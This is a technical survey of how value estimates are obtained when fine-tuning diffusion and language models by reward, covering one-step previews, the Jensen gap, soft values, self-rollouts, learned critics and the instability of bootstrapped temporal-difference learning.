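# Using a Model's Own Predictions as the Value Estimate in Fine-Tuning: Bias, Feedback and Shortcuts

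## Values, previews and self-rollouts in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning by reward adjusts a pretrained generative model so that its outputs score higher on a chosen measure, such as human preference between images or the correctness of answers to math problems. The measure normally applies only to finished outputs, but the model builds each output in many small steps. An image model removes noise a little at a time, and a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) after another. To encourage good steps and discourage bad ones, a training method needs to estimate how well an unfinished output will turn out. Many methods get that estimate from the model they are training.

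It is hard to tell whether a single denoising step helped an image model produce a better image. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two runs on the same prompt. At each step the model predicted the finished image from the noisy one, and PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images, scored the prediction. The noise level t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished image). The score in one run dipped at t = 0.86 and then recovered, while the score in the other fell sharply at t = 0.71. Both runs finished with scores near 0.90. Flow-GRPO, an earlier fine-tuning method, compares a run's final score with the average for its prompt and gives every step of the run the same credit, so it reinforces the poor steps of a run that ends well along with the good ones. Savani and colleagues instead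 credit each step with its *reward gain*, the estimated score after the step minus the estimated score before it. The accuracy of this credit depends on the accuracy of the model's predictions.

### Generation as a series of decisions

In reinforcement learning, a *state* is the situation in which a choice is made, an *action* is the choice, and a *policy* is the rule that gives each action its probability in each state. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase.

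Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, described image generation by diffusion as a reinforcement-learning problem, in a form that later work still uses. The state consists of the prompt, the noise level and the current noisy image. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the policy is the model's distribution over that next image. The reward is zero until the last step, when a reward function scores the finished image. They treated each denoising step as an action because it is a draw from a Gaussian distribution, whose probability is easy to compute, whereas nobody can compute the exact probability that the model produces a given finished image. Standard policy-gradient methods need only the step probabilities. The reward function can be a black box; one of theirs was the file size after JPEG compression. *VGGRPO* (2026)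 applies the same scheme to video, with geometric consistency among the goals.

Text fits the pattern even more directly. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026), the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward arrives only with the token that ends the response.

They also give the three definitions on which everything else rests. The *value* V^π(s) of a state s is the expected final reward if policy π completes the output from there. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same expectation when the next action is a and π takes over afterwards. The *advantage* is the difference, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s). In both settings the action fixes the next state completely, since the chosen token joins the text and the chosen image becomes the current image. No reward arrives along the way either, so the action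 value is simply the value of the next state, and

A^π = V^π(state after the step) − V^π(state before the step).

This difference shows exactly whether the last step helped. A reward gain is the same subtraction with estimates in place of true values. An error that both estimates share cancels out, but any change in the error between them gives the step undeserved credit or blame.

### The penalised objective and the soft value

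A model that pursues reward alone can drift far from what it learned in pretraining. The usual remedy is a penalty for leaving the *reference model*, the pretrained model from which fine-tuning starts. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, write the resulting KL-regularised objective as

maximise E_π[r(x_0)] − α · Σ_t E_π[KL(π(· | x_t) ‖ π_ref(· | x_t))].

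Here x_t is the noisy image at level t, x_0 is the finished image and r is the reward function. E_π is the average over images generated by the policy π, and π_ref is the pretrained reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The positive number α sets how strongly the objective penalizes each departure from the reference model. The best policy under this objective generates images in proportion to p_ref(x_0) · exp(r(x_0)/α), where p_ref(x_0) is the reference model's probability of generating x_0. This reweights the pretrained distribution towards images with high reward.

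The penalty changes the meaning of value. What matters at x_t is now the expected reward minus the penalties still to come, under the best policy. Uehara and colleagues show that this *soft value* has a closed form:

V(x_t) = α log E_ref[exp(r(x_0)/α) | x_t].

E_ref[… | x_t] is an average over the finished images that the reference model would produce from x_t. The proof starts at t = 0, where the soft value is the reward. At each noisier level, exp(V/α) equals the reference model's average of exp(V/α) one denoising step later. Chaining these equalities from the finished image back to x_t gives the formula, which doesn't contain the unknown best policy.

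For example, suppose half of the reference model's completions from x_t earn reward 1 and half earn 0. The ordinary value under the reference model is 0.5, while the soft value is about 0.51 at α = 10, 0.62 at α = 1 and 0.93 at α = 0.1. A small α means a small penalty for departing from the reference model, so the fine-tuned policy can put more probability on the completions that earn 1, and the soft value is close to 1.

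Another difference is that the soft value stays fixed throughout training, because it depends only on the reference model, the reward and α. The ordinary value of the current policy changes whenever training updates that policy, so an estimate made with earlier weights may be out of date. The same argument applies to text, with a partial response in place of x_t.

### The preview

Computing either value exactly would mean averaging over every possible completion. Image models offer a shortcut, the *preview*: a one-step guess at the finished image. For a flow model, a close relative of the diffusion model, the formula is

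x̂_0 = x_t − t · v(x_t, t),

where v is the network's output, the velocity. In pretraining, the noisy image is a mixture, x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · x_1, of a real image x_0 and pure noise x_1. The network learns to predict x_1 − x_0, the direction from image to noise. Were the prediction exact, subtracting t times it from x_t would return x_0.

The network's prediction cannot be exact, because the network receives only x_t, and many pairs of image and noise could have produced the same x_t. Pretraining penalises the squared error, and the mean has the smallest expected squared error, so the network learns the average velocity over all those pairs, weighted by how probable each one is given x_t (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Score Matching*). For a perfectly trained network, the preview is likewise the average of the finished images that x_t could still become. If a noisy image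 could still turn into a dog on the left or a dog on the right, the preview shows a faint dog in both places. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) describes the same mechanism for diffusion models, which regress onto a random target and so learn its conditional average.

Methods that use previews then use r(x̂_0) as the value estimate. Uehara and colleagues warn that the error can be large and that more samples do not reduce it, since the reward of an average image generally differs from the average reward of the images (the Jensen gap). The error arises mostly at high noise, where the possible images differ most. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one-step predictions are often inaccurate there, and avoids them by building each noisy image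 from a clean one with known noise.

Those noisy steps also matter most for several rewards. *ReCAST* (2026) measured the gain from each denoising step in the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by completing every noisy state 16 times. For rewards based on object composition or legible text, the gain was concentrated in the noisy steps, while for others, such as a purely aesthetic score, it was nearly even across steps. A preview can therefore work well for an aesthetic reward but badly for a compositional one in the same model.

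### Four sources of a value estimate

The 16 completions in *ReCAST* are *self-rollouts*, finished outputs sampled from the model itself, starting at the state in question. Besides using previews and self-rollouts, a method can estimate value by training a *critic*, a separate network or head that outputs a value directly, or by using the final reward of the one full sample that training already generated.

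These sources differ in two kinds of error. *Bias* is the gap between the true value and the average of many repeated estimates. *Variance* is the spread of the estimates around their own average. Extra samples reduce variance but do not change bias.

| Source | Extra cost per state | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | One reward score; the network output already exists | Large at high noise, small near t = 0 | None from sampling |
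| Self-rollout | K completions and K scores | None for the policy that does the completing | Falls as 1/K |
| Critic | One network pass, after training a second model or head | Whatever the critic failed to learn | Low |
| Full sample with its final reward | None | None for the policy that generated it | High: a single draw |

The entries for bias refer to the ordinary value. For the soft value, the average of exp(r/α) over reference-model completions is unbiased, but taking its logarithm introduces a small bias that shrinks as K grows.

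Self-rollouts are not the default because they require so much computation. At ten denoising steps per image, running 16 completions from each of the nine intermediate states takes 720 network evaluations, compared with ten for the image itself. Rollouts are also slow for language models. *ProAct* (2026), which trains models to play games, reports that a model with 4 billion parameters needs 3 to 6 seconds to reason through a single move, not counting any rollout of the rest of the game.

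The one-step preview adds almost no network computation, and Savani and colleagues call it "essentially free", but scoring the previews takes extra time. Their experiments also refine each guess with five short denoising steps, so the result is between a preview and a self-rollout. With PickScore, generation time per training iteration rose from 13.7 to 24.4 seconds. With UnifiedReward, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, scoring time alone rose from 48.8 to 114.6 seconds.

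The final reward of a full sample requires no extra computation and is an unbiased estimate of the value of every state on the path. *TDM-R1* (2026) gives this as the justification for applying the reward to the whole path. However, every state on the path receives the same estimate, so distinguishing good steps from bad ones requires comparing many runs.

Critics should fill that gap, but for language models they often do not. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) took about 5,000 unfinished solutions to some 1,000 mathematics problems and estimated the value of each from 20 continuations. They compared critics trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a crude baseline that gives every state of a problem the average reward for that problem. The baseline's mean error was 0.164. The critics' mean errors ranged from 0.152 to 0.169, and only critics tested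 on data they had trained on clearly beat the baseline. Part of each error comes from noise in the estimated values, because 20 right-or-wrong continuations leave a standard error of up to 0.11. But that noise cannot explain why the critics' outputs clustered tightly around the problem average. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) suggests that this happens because all states within one response share the same final reward as their training target, so the loss favours giving them similar values.

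Many methods combine a critic's estimates with the final reward, using a setting called λ to control the mix. According to *Le Critique* (2026), λ = 1 trains on the final reward alone, which adds no bias but may have high variance. Lower settings also use the critic's own later estimates (bootstrapping), which reduces variance but introduces the critic's errors. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, critics trained at λ = 1 were slightly more accurate than those trained at 0.95. For image models, *DRM* (2026) builds a different kind of critic, a reward model made from pretrained diffusion weights that can score noisy images directly, without predicting the finished image.

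A biased source can be more accurate than an unbiased one. Lee and colleagues tested this by estimating the gradient of the soft value (the direction in which a small change to x_t raises it most) on a two-dimensional problem with a known answer. One-step previews were badly biased at high noise, while full rollouts were unbiased but needed many more samples. When samples were scarce, denoising part of the way and taking a preview from there could be more accurate than a full rollout, because the preview averages over the remaining uncertainty, which reduces the variance. This tradeoff of some bias for less variance does not depend on the dimension. But images have far more than two dimensions, and a reward model may respond to a blurred average much less smoothly than the simple reward in this test.

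### Three questions that sort the cases

Bias and variance describe an estimate at one point in training. Training then acts on that estimate, and the effects depend on the estimate's source.

A value is defined for a particular policy, and the policy used to predict it is often not the one being trained. *ProAct* avoids slow rollouts by letting a random player finish the game. In the puzzle game 2048, this yields more than 1,000 rollouts in under three seconds and an estimate with little variance, but the estimate measures how good a position is for a player who moves at random. Savani and colleagues use a policy much closer to the one being trained. They predict with the current model, but run it without the random noise that the sampler adds during training.

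The score for a predicted endpoint can come from outside the model being trained, as it does with PickScore, JPEG file size or an answer key. If the model grades its own completions instead, one misconception may produce both the wrong answer and the high score. An outside check avoids that problem, but it still scores a prediction, and a reward model trained on clean pictures has little basis for judging a predicted picture with a faint dog on each side.

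Methods differ in whether a policy update can change the predictor. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) estimates value using short completions from a frozen reference model, and the estimate is accurate at low noise. Training can alter the noisy image that enters this predictor but not how the predictor finishes it. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) estimates value from the policy's own internal activations, which takes very little compute, but every policy update shifts the inputs to the estimate. The guesses in the work of Savani and colleagues also change with the policy. When the predictor can change in this way, an update can raise the estimated value by improving the unfinished image or by changing only the guess about it. The argument that a preview is an average also applies only to the pretrained weights, because fine-tuning by reward no longer fits v to the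 mean of x_1 − x_0.

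## Why the reward of a denoised preview differs from the expected reward

Even when the network is perfectly trained, the reward of a preview can be a poor estimate of the value. The reason is the Jensen gap, the difference between the average reward of the finished images that x_t could become and the reward of their average, the preview:

J(x_t) = E[r(x_0) | x_t] − r(E[x_0 | x_t]).

The preview's reward equals the expected reward if the reward function is linear, because averaging before or after applying a linear function gives the same result. Most reward functions are nonlinear, and for these the gap between the two depends on how much the finished image can still vary.

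### Two possible outcomes

Suppose a finished sample is a single number, +1 or −1 with equal chance, and x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. By Bayes' rule, the odds of +1 against −1 given x_t are exp(2(1 − t)x_t/t²). Averaging +1 and −1 with these odds gives the preview:

x̂_0 = tanh((1 − t)x_t/t²).

Now let the reward be 1 − x². Every finished sample scores 0, so the value is 0 at every noisy state. If the reward is x² instead, every finished sample scores 1, so the value is 1 at every noisy state. The previews score as follows.

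| t | x_t | Preview | Preview's score under 1 − x² (value 0) | Preview's score under x² (value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.062 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.762 | 0.420 | 0.580 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

At t = 0.8, the final sample has a 53% chance of being +1 and a 47% chance of being −1. The preview is close to 0, a value the model never produces. Its reward under 1 − x² is therefore close to the maximum of 1, although +1 and −1 both score 0. By t = 0.2 the outcome is settled and the error has vanished. The preview scores too high if the reward function curves downwards and too low if it curves upwards.

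For images, the reward of a denoised preview can be higher or lower than the expected reward. It is probably too high when the reward favors small JPEG files, as one used by Black and colleagues does, because a blurred average compresses better than the sharp images it averages. This reward probably behaves like 1 − x². A reward for legible text probably behaves like x², so the preview's reward is too low, because the average of two readable signs is unreadable.

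The error also distorts reward gains. Under the reward 1 − x², a run that passes through the three states in the table gets −0.58 for the first stretch and −0.42 for the second, although the expected reward doesn't change in either. Under x², it gets undeserved credit of +0.58 and +0.42.

### A bound from smoothness

How large can the gap be? Suppose the gradient of r changes by at most L times the distance moved. Then, as Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance*, write in their derivation, every finished sample x satisfies

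r(x) ≤ r(x̂_0) + ∇r(x̂_0) · (x − x̂_0) + (L/2)‖x − x̂_0‖².

Averaging both sides over the samples that x_t could become removes the middle term, because x̂_0 is the average of those samples. The last term becomes L/2 times the trace of the posterior covariance (the sum of the coordinates' variances given x_t). So the expected reward exceeds the preview's reward by at most (L/2) · tr Cov[x_0 | x_t]. *One step further with Monte-Carlo sampler to guide diffusion better* (2026) proves the same bound in the other direction.

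The bound is tight when the reward has curvature of magnitude L in every direction and at every point, always with the same sign. The function 1 − x² has L = 2, and the variance of the outcome at t = 0.8 is 0.996. The bound is therefore 0.996, which equals the error in the table.

For a real image reward, the bound is rarely informative. It assumes the steepest curvature in every direction, but the actual gap depends only on curvature along the directions that are still undecided, where upward and downward curvature can cancel. The trace adds up variances over many thousands of coordinates, so the bound can easily exceed the whole range of the reward. A pass-or-fail reward, such as whether the picture contains exactly three cats, jumps at a threshold and has no finite L. Models such as Stable Diffusion also average in a compressed latent space and decode afterwards, so L has to cover the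 decoder as well as the reward model. The bound does show why the gap closes for smooth rewards as t approaches 0, but we can't use it to determine the noise level at which a particular preview becomes safe to use.

### Expected reward and soft value

Under the KL-regularised objective, the value to estimate is the soft value, so using a preview's reward involves two approximations. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen et al., 2025) distinguishes between them. The usual methods replace the soft value with the expected reward, and then replace the expected reward with the reward of the preview.

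The two-point model can isolate each error. Let the reward be x itself and take the undecided state x_t = 0. The preview's reward and the expected reward are both 0, so there is no Jensen gap. The soft value at α = 1 is log((e + 1/e)/2) = log cosh 1, or about 0.43, so the whole error is the difference between the soft value and the expected reward. If the reward is 1 − x² instead, both outcomes score 0, so the soft value equals the expected reward and the whole error is the Jensen gap.

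The soft value is never below the expected reward. Overestimating the expected reward with a preview therefore at least partly offsets the gap between the expected reward and the soft value, while underestimating it adds to that gap.

Whether the soft value matters in practice depends on α. Kim (2026), in *VaLoP*, expands it as the expected reward plus Var[r(x_0) | x_t]/(2α), plus smaller terms, and keeps only the expected reward. In the two-point model with reward x, the correction is 0.05 at α = 10, which matches the true difference between the soft value and the expected reward. At α = 1, the correction is 0.5 and the true difference is 0.43. At α = 0.1, the correction is 5 and the true difference is 0.93, so the expansion is no longer accurate, and the expected reward misses nearly all of the soft value. Dropping the correction is reasonable only when α is large compared with the spread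 of the rewards. *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly concludes that, for methods that steer sampling with preview gradients, the approximation error has a lower bound that grows in proportion to the guidance strength, which plays the role of 1/α.

### Random and deterministic samplers

So far, the value has been the average reward over all outcomes compatible with x_t. That is correct for a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, in the amount that exactly reverses the noising process. A deterministic sampler instead follows the velocity from x_t to one endpoint. Its value is the reward of that endpoint, so there is no averaging and no Jensen gap. The preview can still be wrong, because it extends the current velocity in a straight line while the sampler's path may bend.

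In the two-point model, the paths bend strongly. Deterministic paths cannot cross, and by symmetry the path that starts at 0 stays at 0, so every path from a positive state ends at +1. From x_t = 0.2 at t = 0.8, the path moves slightly towards 0 until about t = 0.6, then turns and climbs to +1. The straight line from the same point ends at 0.06.

| Reward at t = 0.8, x_t = 0.2 | Preview | Deterministic completion | Average over random completions |
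|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 1 − x² | 0.996 | 0 | 0 |

For the reward x, the preview matches the expected reward exactly for a random sampler but is off by 0.94 for a deterministic one. The table also shows that, for a random sampler, finishing the image without noise corrects the estimate when the reward is 1 − x² but introduces an error when the reward is x. This matters for the method of Savani and colleagues, which predicts endpoints without the sampler's noise.

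In *Diamond Maps*, Holderrieth, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to networks that jump deterministically to an endpoint, because the value depends on "all possible futures". They call the preview approximation "highly biased" and train a network that draws a different possible endpoint at each call.

### Do straight paths make previews adequate?

Many current image models are rectified flows, which are trained using straight lines between images and noise. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment*, argue that for such models the reward of the one-step prediction approximates the value well. If the sampler's path is straight, the current velocity points at the endpoint and a single step reaches it. The paper bases its value gradient on this prediction and adds a learned correction. Lee and colleagues show that such a correction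 removes the bias only if it exactly captures the gap between the prediction's reward and the value.

Straight training lines do not necessarily produce straight sampling paths. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) states that the learned flow is straight if and only if the training lines do not cross, and that a single step is exact only then. The lines do cross in the two-point model, where the state x_t = 0.2 at t = 0.8 lies on both the line from noise 0 to the sample +1 and the line from noise 0.5 to the sample −1. The network can output only one velocity there, so it learns the average of the two, and the resulting path follows neither line. *Root-Selecting Fixed-Point Inversion for Rectified Flows via Trajectory Straightness* (2026) identifies this averaging and errors in the trained network as two causes of curved paths in practice. *FlowAWR* (2026) also notes that a model's trajectories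 need not follow its training lines.

Even if the flow were perfectly straight, the preview would be guaranteed to match the final sample only with a deterministic sampler. A sampler that adds noise moves the state between straight paths, so it can reach several endpoints from the same x_t, but the preview shows only one. The straightness argument is sound for a deterministic sampler late in denoising, when few training lines still cross. It gives little support for using previews at high noise or as value estimates for a policy that samples at random.

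### The gradient error is a covariance

Some methods use the gradient of the estimate, and Kim derived the exact error of that gradient in October 2026. When x_t moves, the finished images that it could become keep their rewards, and only their probabilities change. The log-probability of an outcome x_0 changes at the rate (1 − t)/t² · (x_0 − x̂_0), so a nudge to x_t favours outcomes that lie in the direction of the nudge. Weighting these changes by the rewards gives the gradient of the expected reward:

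∇V(x_t) = (1 − t)/t² · Cov[x_0, r(x_0) | x_t].

The gradient of the preview's reward has the same form, except that r̄, the straight-line approximation of the reward at x̂_0, takes the place of r. Subtracting one from the other leaves the error:

−(1 − t)/t² · Cov[x_0, r(x_0) − r̄(x_0) | x_t].

The preview's gradient is therefore exact for a linear reward, but it misses any part of the reward that is not linear over the possible outcomes. For a smooth reward, the error disappears as the outcomes converge near t = 0, but it can be large while they still form separate clusters.

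Kim concludes that the error grows with noise. This fairly describes the covariance, but the factor (1 − t)/t² shrinks to zero at pure noise and can reverse the trend. Under the reward 1 − x², the true gradient is zero everywhere. The preview's gradient is −0.04, −1.28 and 0 at the three states in the first table, so the error is largest at the middle state, where the gradient pushes strongly towards the undecided point. Kim acknowledges the same complication for learned value models. *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) reports that preview gradients give a weak signal at high noise. The true gradient shares part of that weakness because it contains the same factor.

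Kim first tested the theory on a mixture of three Gaussian clusters in two dimensions, where the exact value is known. Samples started at t = 0.9 from the correct distribution, so any error in the result had to come from the guidance. As noise increased, the preview's gradient differed more in direction from the exact gradient, and guided samples bunched near the centre of the rewarded cluster. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, found similar bunching in closed form for Gaussian mixtures with quadratic rewards. They traced it to estimating the soft value's average from a finite number of samples, and showed that such estimates also fail to identify the clusters with the highest reward.

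No one knows the exact value for Stable Diffusion 3.5, so Kim measured the effect of one guided step. Kim took 16 noisy states from each of four noise bands, moved each a small distance along the preview's gradient, and compared average scores over eight random completions, using HPSv2, a model of human preferences, as the scorer. Steps at high noise raised the score less than half as much as steps at low noise. This agrees with the theory but is weaker evidence than the two-dimensional test, because the value may be flatter at high noise, in which case even the exact gradient would raise the score less there.

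The derivation assumes that the preview is the average of the possible finished images, in which case the matrix of its derivatives with respect to x_t must be symmetric. Most image models sample with classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the network's outputs with and without the prompt. Kim found that, with this guidance, the matrix of the velocity's derivatives in Stable Diffusion 3.5 is strongly asymmetric. The preview is then no longer the average of the possible finished images, and the error in its reward includes more than the Jensen gap.

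### Measured errors by noise level

*Diffusion Tree Sampling* measures the error in the preview itself. Jain and colleagues trained a diffusion model with 100 noise levels on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians and compared its one-step predictions with real samples. The predictions were accurate at low noise and got steadily worse as the noise increased. The paper describes the value estimates at high noise as "essentially random", which is slightly misleading. A perfect preview of pure noise is always the same point, the average of the whole dataset, so it is uninformative rather than random. The mean squared error of a perfect preview equals the trace of the posterior covariance, the quantity in the smoothness bound, so much of the measured error would remain even with a flawless network.

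They then tested value estimates directly, taking the log-average of the exponentiated rewards from 1,000 completions of each noisy state as the true soft value. Previews had high bias and high variance, and both generally got worse at higher noise levels. The same was true of single completions with DDIM, a sampler usually run without added noise. Because the target was the soft value, the measured bias combines the Jensen gap with the difference between expected and soft value. In one of their two test problems, the reward was minus half the squared distance from the origin, so the smoothness bound is an equality and an exact preview overstates the expected reward by half the trace. Their own method stores completions in a tree and passes final rewards back to earlier states, which lowered both bias and variance when using a million network evaluations.

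The pattern extends beyond two dimensions. *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction* (2026) tested a model that generates DNA sequences, using full completions as the reference for measuring error. Scoring the model's clean prediction directly gave a much larger error than averaging the scores of sampled predictions, and the average's error fell as the number of samples rose from 5 to 50.

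One response is to use previews only late in denoising. Ding and colleagues did this when training a diffusion policy to control simulated robots, with a critic scoring the predicted action. Guiding the last 10 of 20 denoising steps worked best, while guiding only the last 5 helped less and guiding the last 15 slightly hurt performance. They attribute the drop to noisy early predictions, but the experiment does not rule out that the critic scored those predictions poorly because it had never seen any like them.

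### Learning the expected reward from noisy images

A method can avoid the Jensen gap by averaging the rewards of possible clean images instead of scoring their average. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) does this by joining the early layers of a frozen diffusion model, which can already process noisy inputs, to the later layers of a pretrained reward model. The joined network is trained to predict a real image's score from a noisy copy. Many clean images could produce the same noisy one, so training with squared error pushes the prediction towards the average of their scores, E[r(x_0) | x_t]. The researchers chose this target over the soft value because it made training more stable. Adapting one reward model to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium took about 10 GPU-hours at 512 × 512 resolution.

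They also stitched HPSv3, a larger preference model, and tested how often it agreed with people about which of two images was better. It agreed 85.5% of the time on clean images, 84.5% at t = 0.5, 80.9% at t = 0.75 and 75.7% at t = 0.9. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because noise destroys information about the image and even a perfect value model would agree less often with people's judgements of the clean original.

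The stitched model guided sampling somewhat better than preview gradients did. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it raised the HPSv2 score to 0.348, against 0.335 with previews and 0.283 without guidance, and cut the time per image from 52.8 to 16.5 seconds. Kim's later comparison was less favourable. The stitched model had a smaller lead over previews on HPSv2, with 0.366 against 0.361. On GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, it scored 0.647, while the unguided model scored 0.694 and previews scored 0.711.

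Kim's theory offers a reason. The stitched model learns averages over its training images without a prompt, whereas the generator produces images for a particular prompt. Near t = 0, the noisy image determines the outcome, so the mismatch hardly matters. At high noise, the network predicts the average reward over its training images rather than over the images the generator would produce for the prompt. Training on the generator's own samples would remove the mismatch but make the targets noisier.

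VaLoP reduces both errors by taking one deterministic step from x_t to a less noisy state, evaluating the stitched model there and carrying the gradient back to x_t. A step of length zero gives ordinary stitched guidance, and a step all the way to t = 0 gives the preview. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, results were best when the step stopped at 60% to 80% of the current noise level, and quality fell as the step got shorter or longer than that. At 60%, the HPSv2 score was 0.382 and the GenEval score was 0.726, both higher than with either of the other methods. According to Kim's analysis, shorter steps tend to keep more of the stitched model's error, while longer steps bring in more of the preview's error.

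## When value estimates learned from other estimates reinforce their own errors

A critic's errors can grow during training because its targets may contain its own earlier estimates, including their mistakes. The errors described so far do not grow by themselves. With frozen weights, the preview of a given noisy image is equally wrong every time it is computed.

### Learning one estimate from another

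The simplest way to train a critic is to wait for the final reward and move the value estimate towards it. *Temporal-difference (TD) learning* instead updates the estimate after each step. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, it moves V(s) towards the target r + γV(s′), where the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, give the example of predicting every day a stock index's value at the end of the year. If today's prediction is much lower than yesterday's, TD learning treats yesterday's as too high and corrects it immediately, without waiting for the year to end.

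Training an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is *bootstrapping*. For a critic with weights w, the update is

w ← w + η · (r + γV(s′) − V(s)) · ∇V(s),

where η is the step size and ∇V(s) is the direction in which a change to the weights raises V(s) fastest. The difference in brackets is the *TD error*. The update treats the target as a constant (a *stop-gradient*), although the target also depends on w. A step that raises V(s) towards its target may therefore raise the target too.

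A bias is *self-reinforcing* if an update multiplies the current error by a factor above 1. If the factor is always c, n updates multiply the error by cⁿ.

### The two-state example

The standard example comes from *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997). State A leads to state B, and all rewards are 0. The critic has a single weight w and estimates the value of A as w and B as 2w. Both true values are 0, so the estimates are off by w and 2w.

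Suppose training uses only the transition from A to B, with step size 0.1 and discount 0.9. Then

w ← w + 0.1 · (0 + 0.9 · 2w − w) = 1.08w.

If w starts at 10, the target is 18, and the update raises w to 10.8. But the target is now 19.44, so the gap has widened from 8 to 8.64. After 100 updates, the error is about 2,200 times its original size. A smaller step size only slows the growth, and the error grows at any discount above 0.5. If the target were the actual return of 0, each update would multiply w by 0.9 and the error would shrink toward zero.

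Now add an equally frequent update at B. If B ends the episode, its target is 0, and the update is

w ← w + 0.1 · (0 − 2w) · 2 = 0.6w.

One update at each state multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6 = 0.648, so the error shrinks by about a third each time.

The result depends on B ending the episode. In the version that Sutton and colleagues analyse, B can lead back to itself forever. An update at B then shrinks w only slightly, multiplying it by 0.96. One update at each state multiplies w by 1.037 overall, so the error still grows. Two updates at B for each one at A would be just enough to make the error shrink, and a policy that followed these transitions would visit B far more often than that. Even with equally frequent updates, the error would shrink if B had roughly a one in ten chance of ending the episode.

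Image and text generation always ends, and the last step receives a true reward, so fine-tuning is more like the safe version of the example, as long as the training data include the final steps.

### What the 1997 theorem guarantees

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also proved that TD learning converges with probability 1 under certain conditions. The table lists the main conditions and whether each holds when a neural-network critic learns alongside the policy.

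| Premise of the theorem | In fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| The policy is fixed, and every state recurs with a steady long-run frequency | Fails while training changes the policy |
| Updates use states in the order in which this policy visits them | Holds for fresh samples; fails for samples from an older policy |
| The estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features, none of them redundant | Fails for a neural network, whose features change during training |
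| Step sizes follow a schedule set in advance and never increase; their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite | Fails for a constant learning rate |
| The discount is below 1 | Often fails, since language-model training commonly uses γ = 1 |

The theorem also sets conditions on the variance of rewards and features and on how quickly the process settles down, but these hold automatically when the number of states is finite.

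The proof defines the distance between two value functions as their root-mean-square difference, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it. Computing new targets from both functions shrinks this distance to at most γ times its previous value. Replacing each set of targets with the nearest function the critic can represent never increases the distance. Repeating the two steps therefore moves the value estimate toward a fixed point. If training visits states with different frequencies than the policy does, the replacement step can increase the distance.

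The theorem also bounds the error that remains at the end:

‖V_TD − V^π‖ ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) · ‖V_best − V^π‖.

V_TD is the estimate that training converges to, V^π is the true value, and V_best is the closest function that the critic can represent. At λ = 1 (training on actual returns), the factor is 1 and the critic reaches V_best. At λ = 0 (bootstrapping after every step), the factor is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. A footnote credits V. Papavassiliou with a tighter bound that lowers the 10 to about 2.3. As γ approaches 1, both the original factor and the tighter one grow without limit unless λ = 1. Separate proofs cover undiscounted processes that end, so γ = 1 does not by itself rule out convergence.

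The failure of the linearity premise is more serious. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a three-state example in which the critic has one weight and its possible value functions lie along a spiral. The critic diverges even with a fixed policy, on-policy data and a discount below 1. They called the construction "somewhat contrived" and left open whether neural networks could behave this way. A linear value head on a frozen network would satisfy the premise but would make the critic less flexible.

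The theorem does not cover a changing policy either. If the policy eventually settles, the result applies from then on, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy point to examples in which the policy never settles. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an informal reason for optimism about on-policy training, which is that a better value function improves the policy that supplies the data, so the two can become consistent. This argument describes what tends to happen and provides no error bound.

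### The deadly triad in practice

Researchers call the combination of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data the *deadly triad*. Function approximation means states share weights, so an update at one state changes the estimates at others. Off-policy data come from a source other than the policy whose value the critic estimates, such as an older policy or a learned model that generates states.

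The estimates in the two-state example diverge only when all three conditions hold. Training on actual returns makes w shrink, and so does training on the policy's own transitions. If A and B had separate weights, training on A alone would leave B's estimate unchanged, and A's estimate would settle at 0.9 times B's, which is wrong but finite.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) tested how often this happens with deep Q-networks, neural networks that learn to play Atari video games from the screen image. They use *Q-learning*, which trains the action value Q(s, a) towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. They also learn from stored transitions that older policies generated, so all three ingredients are present.

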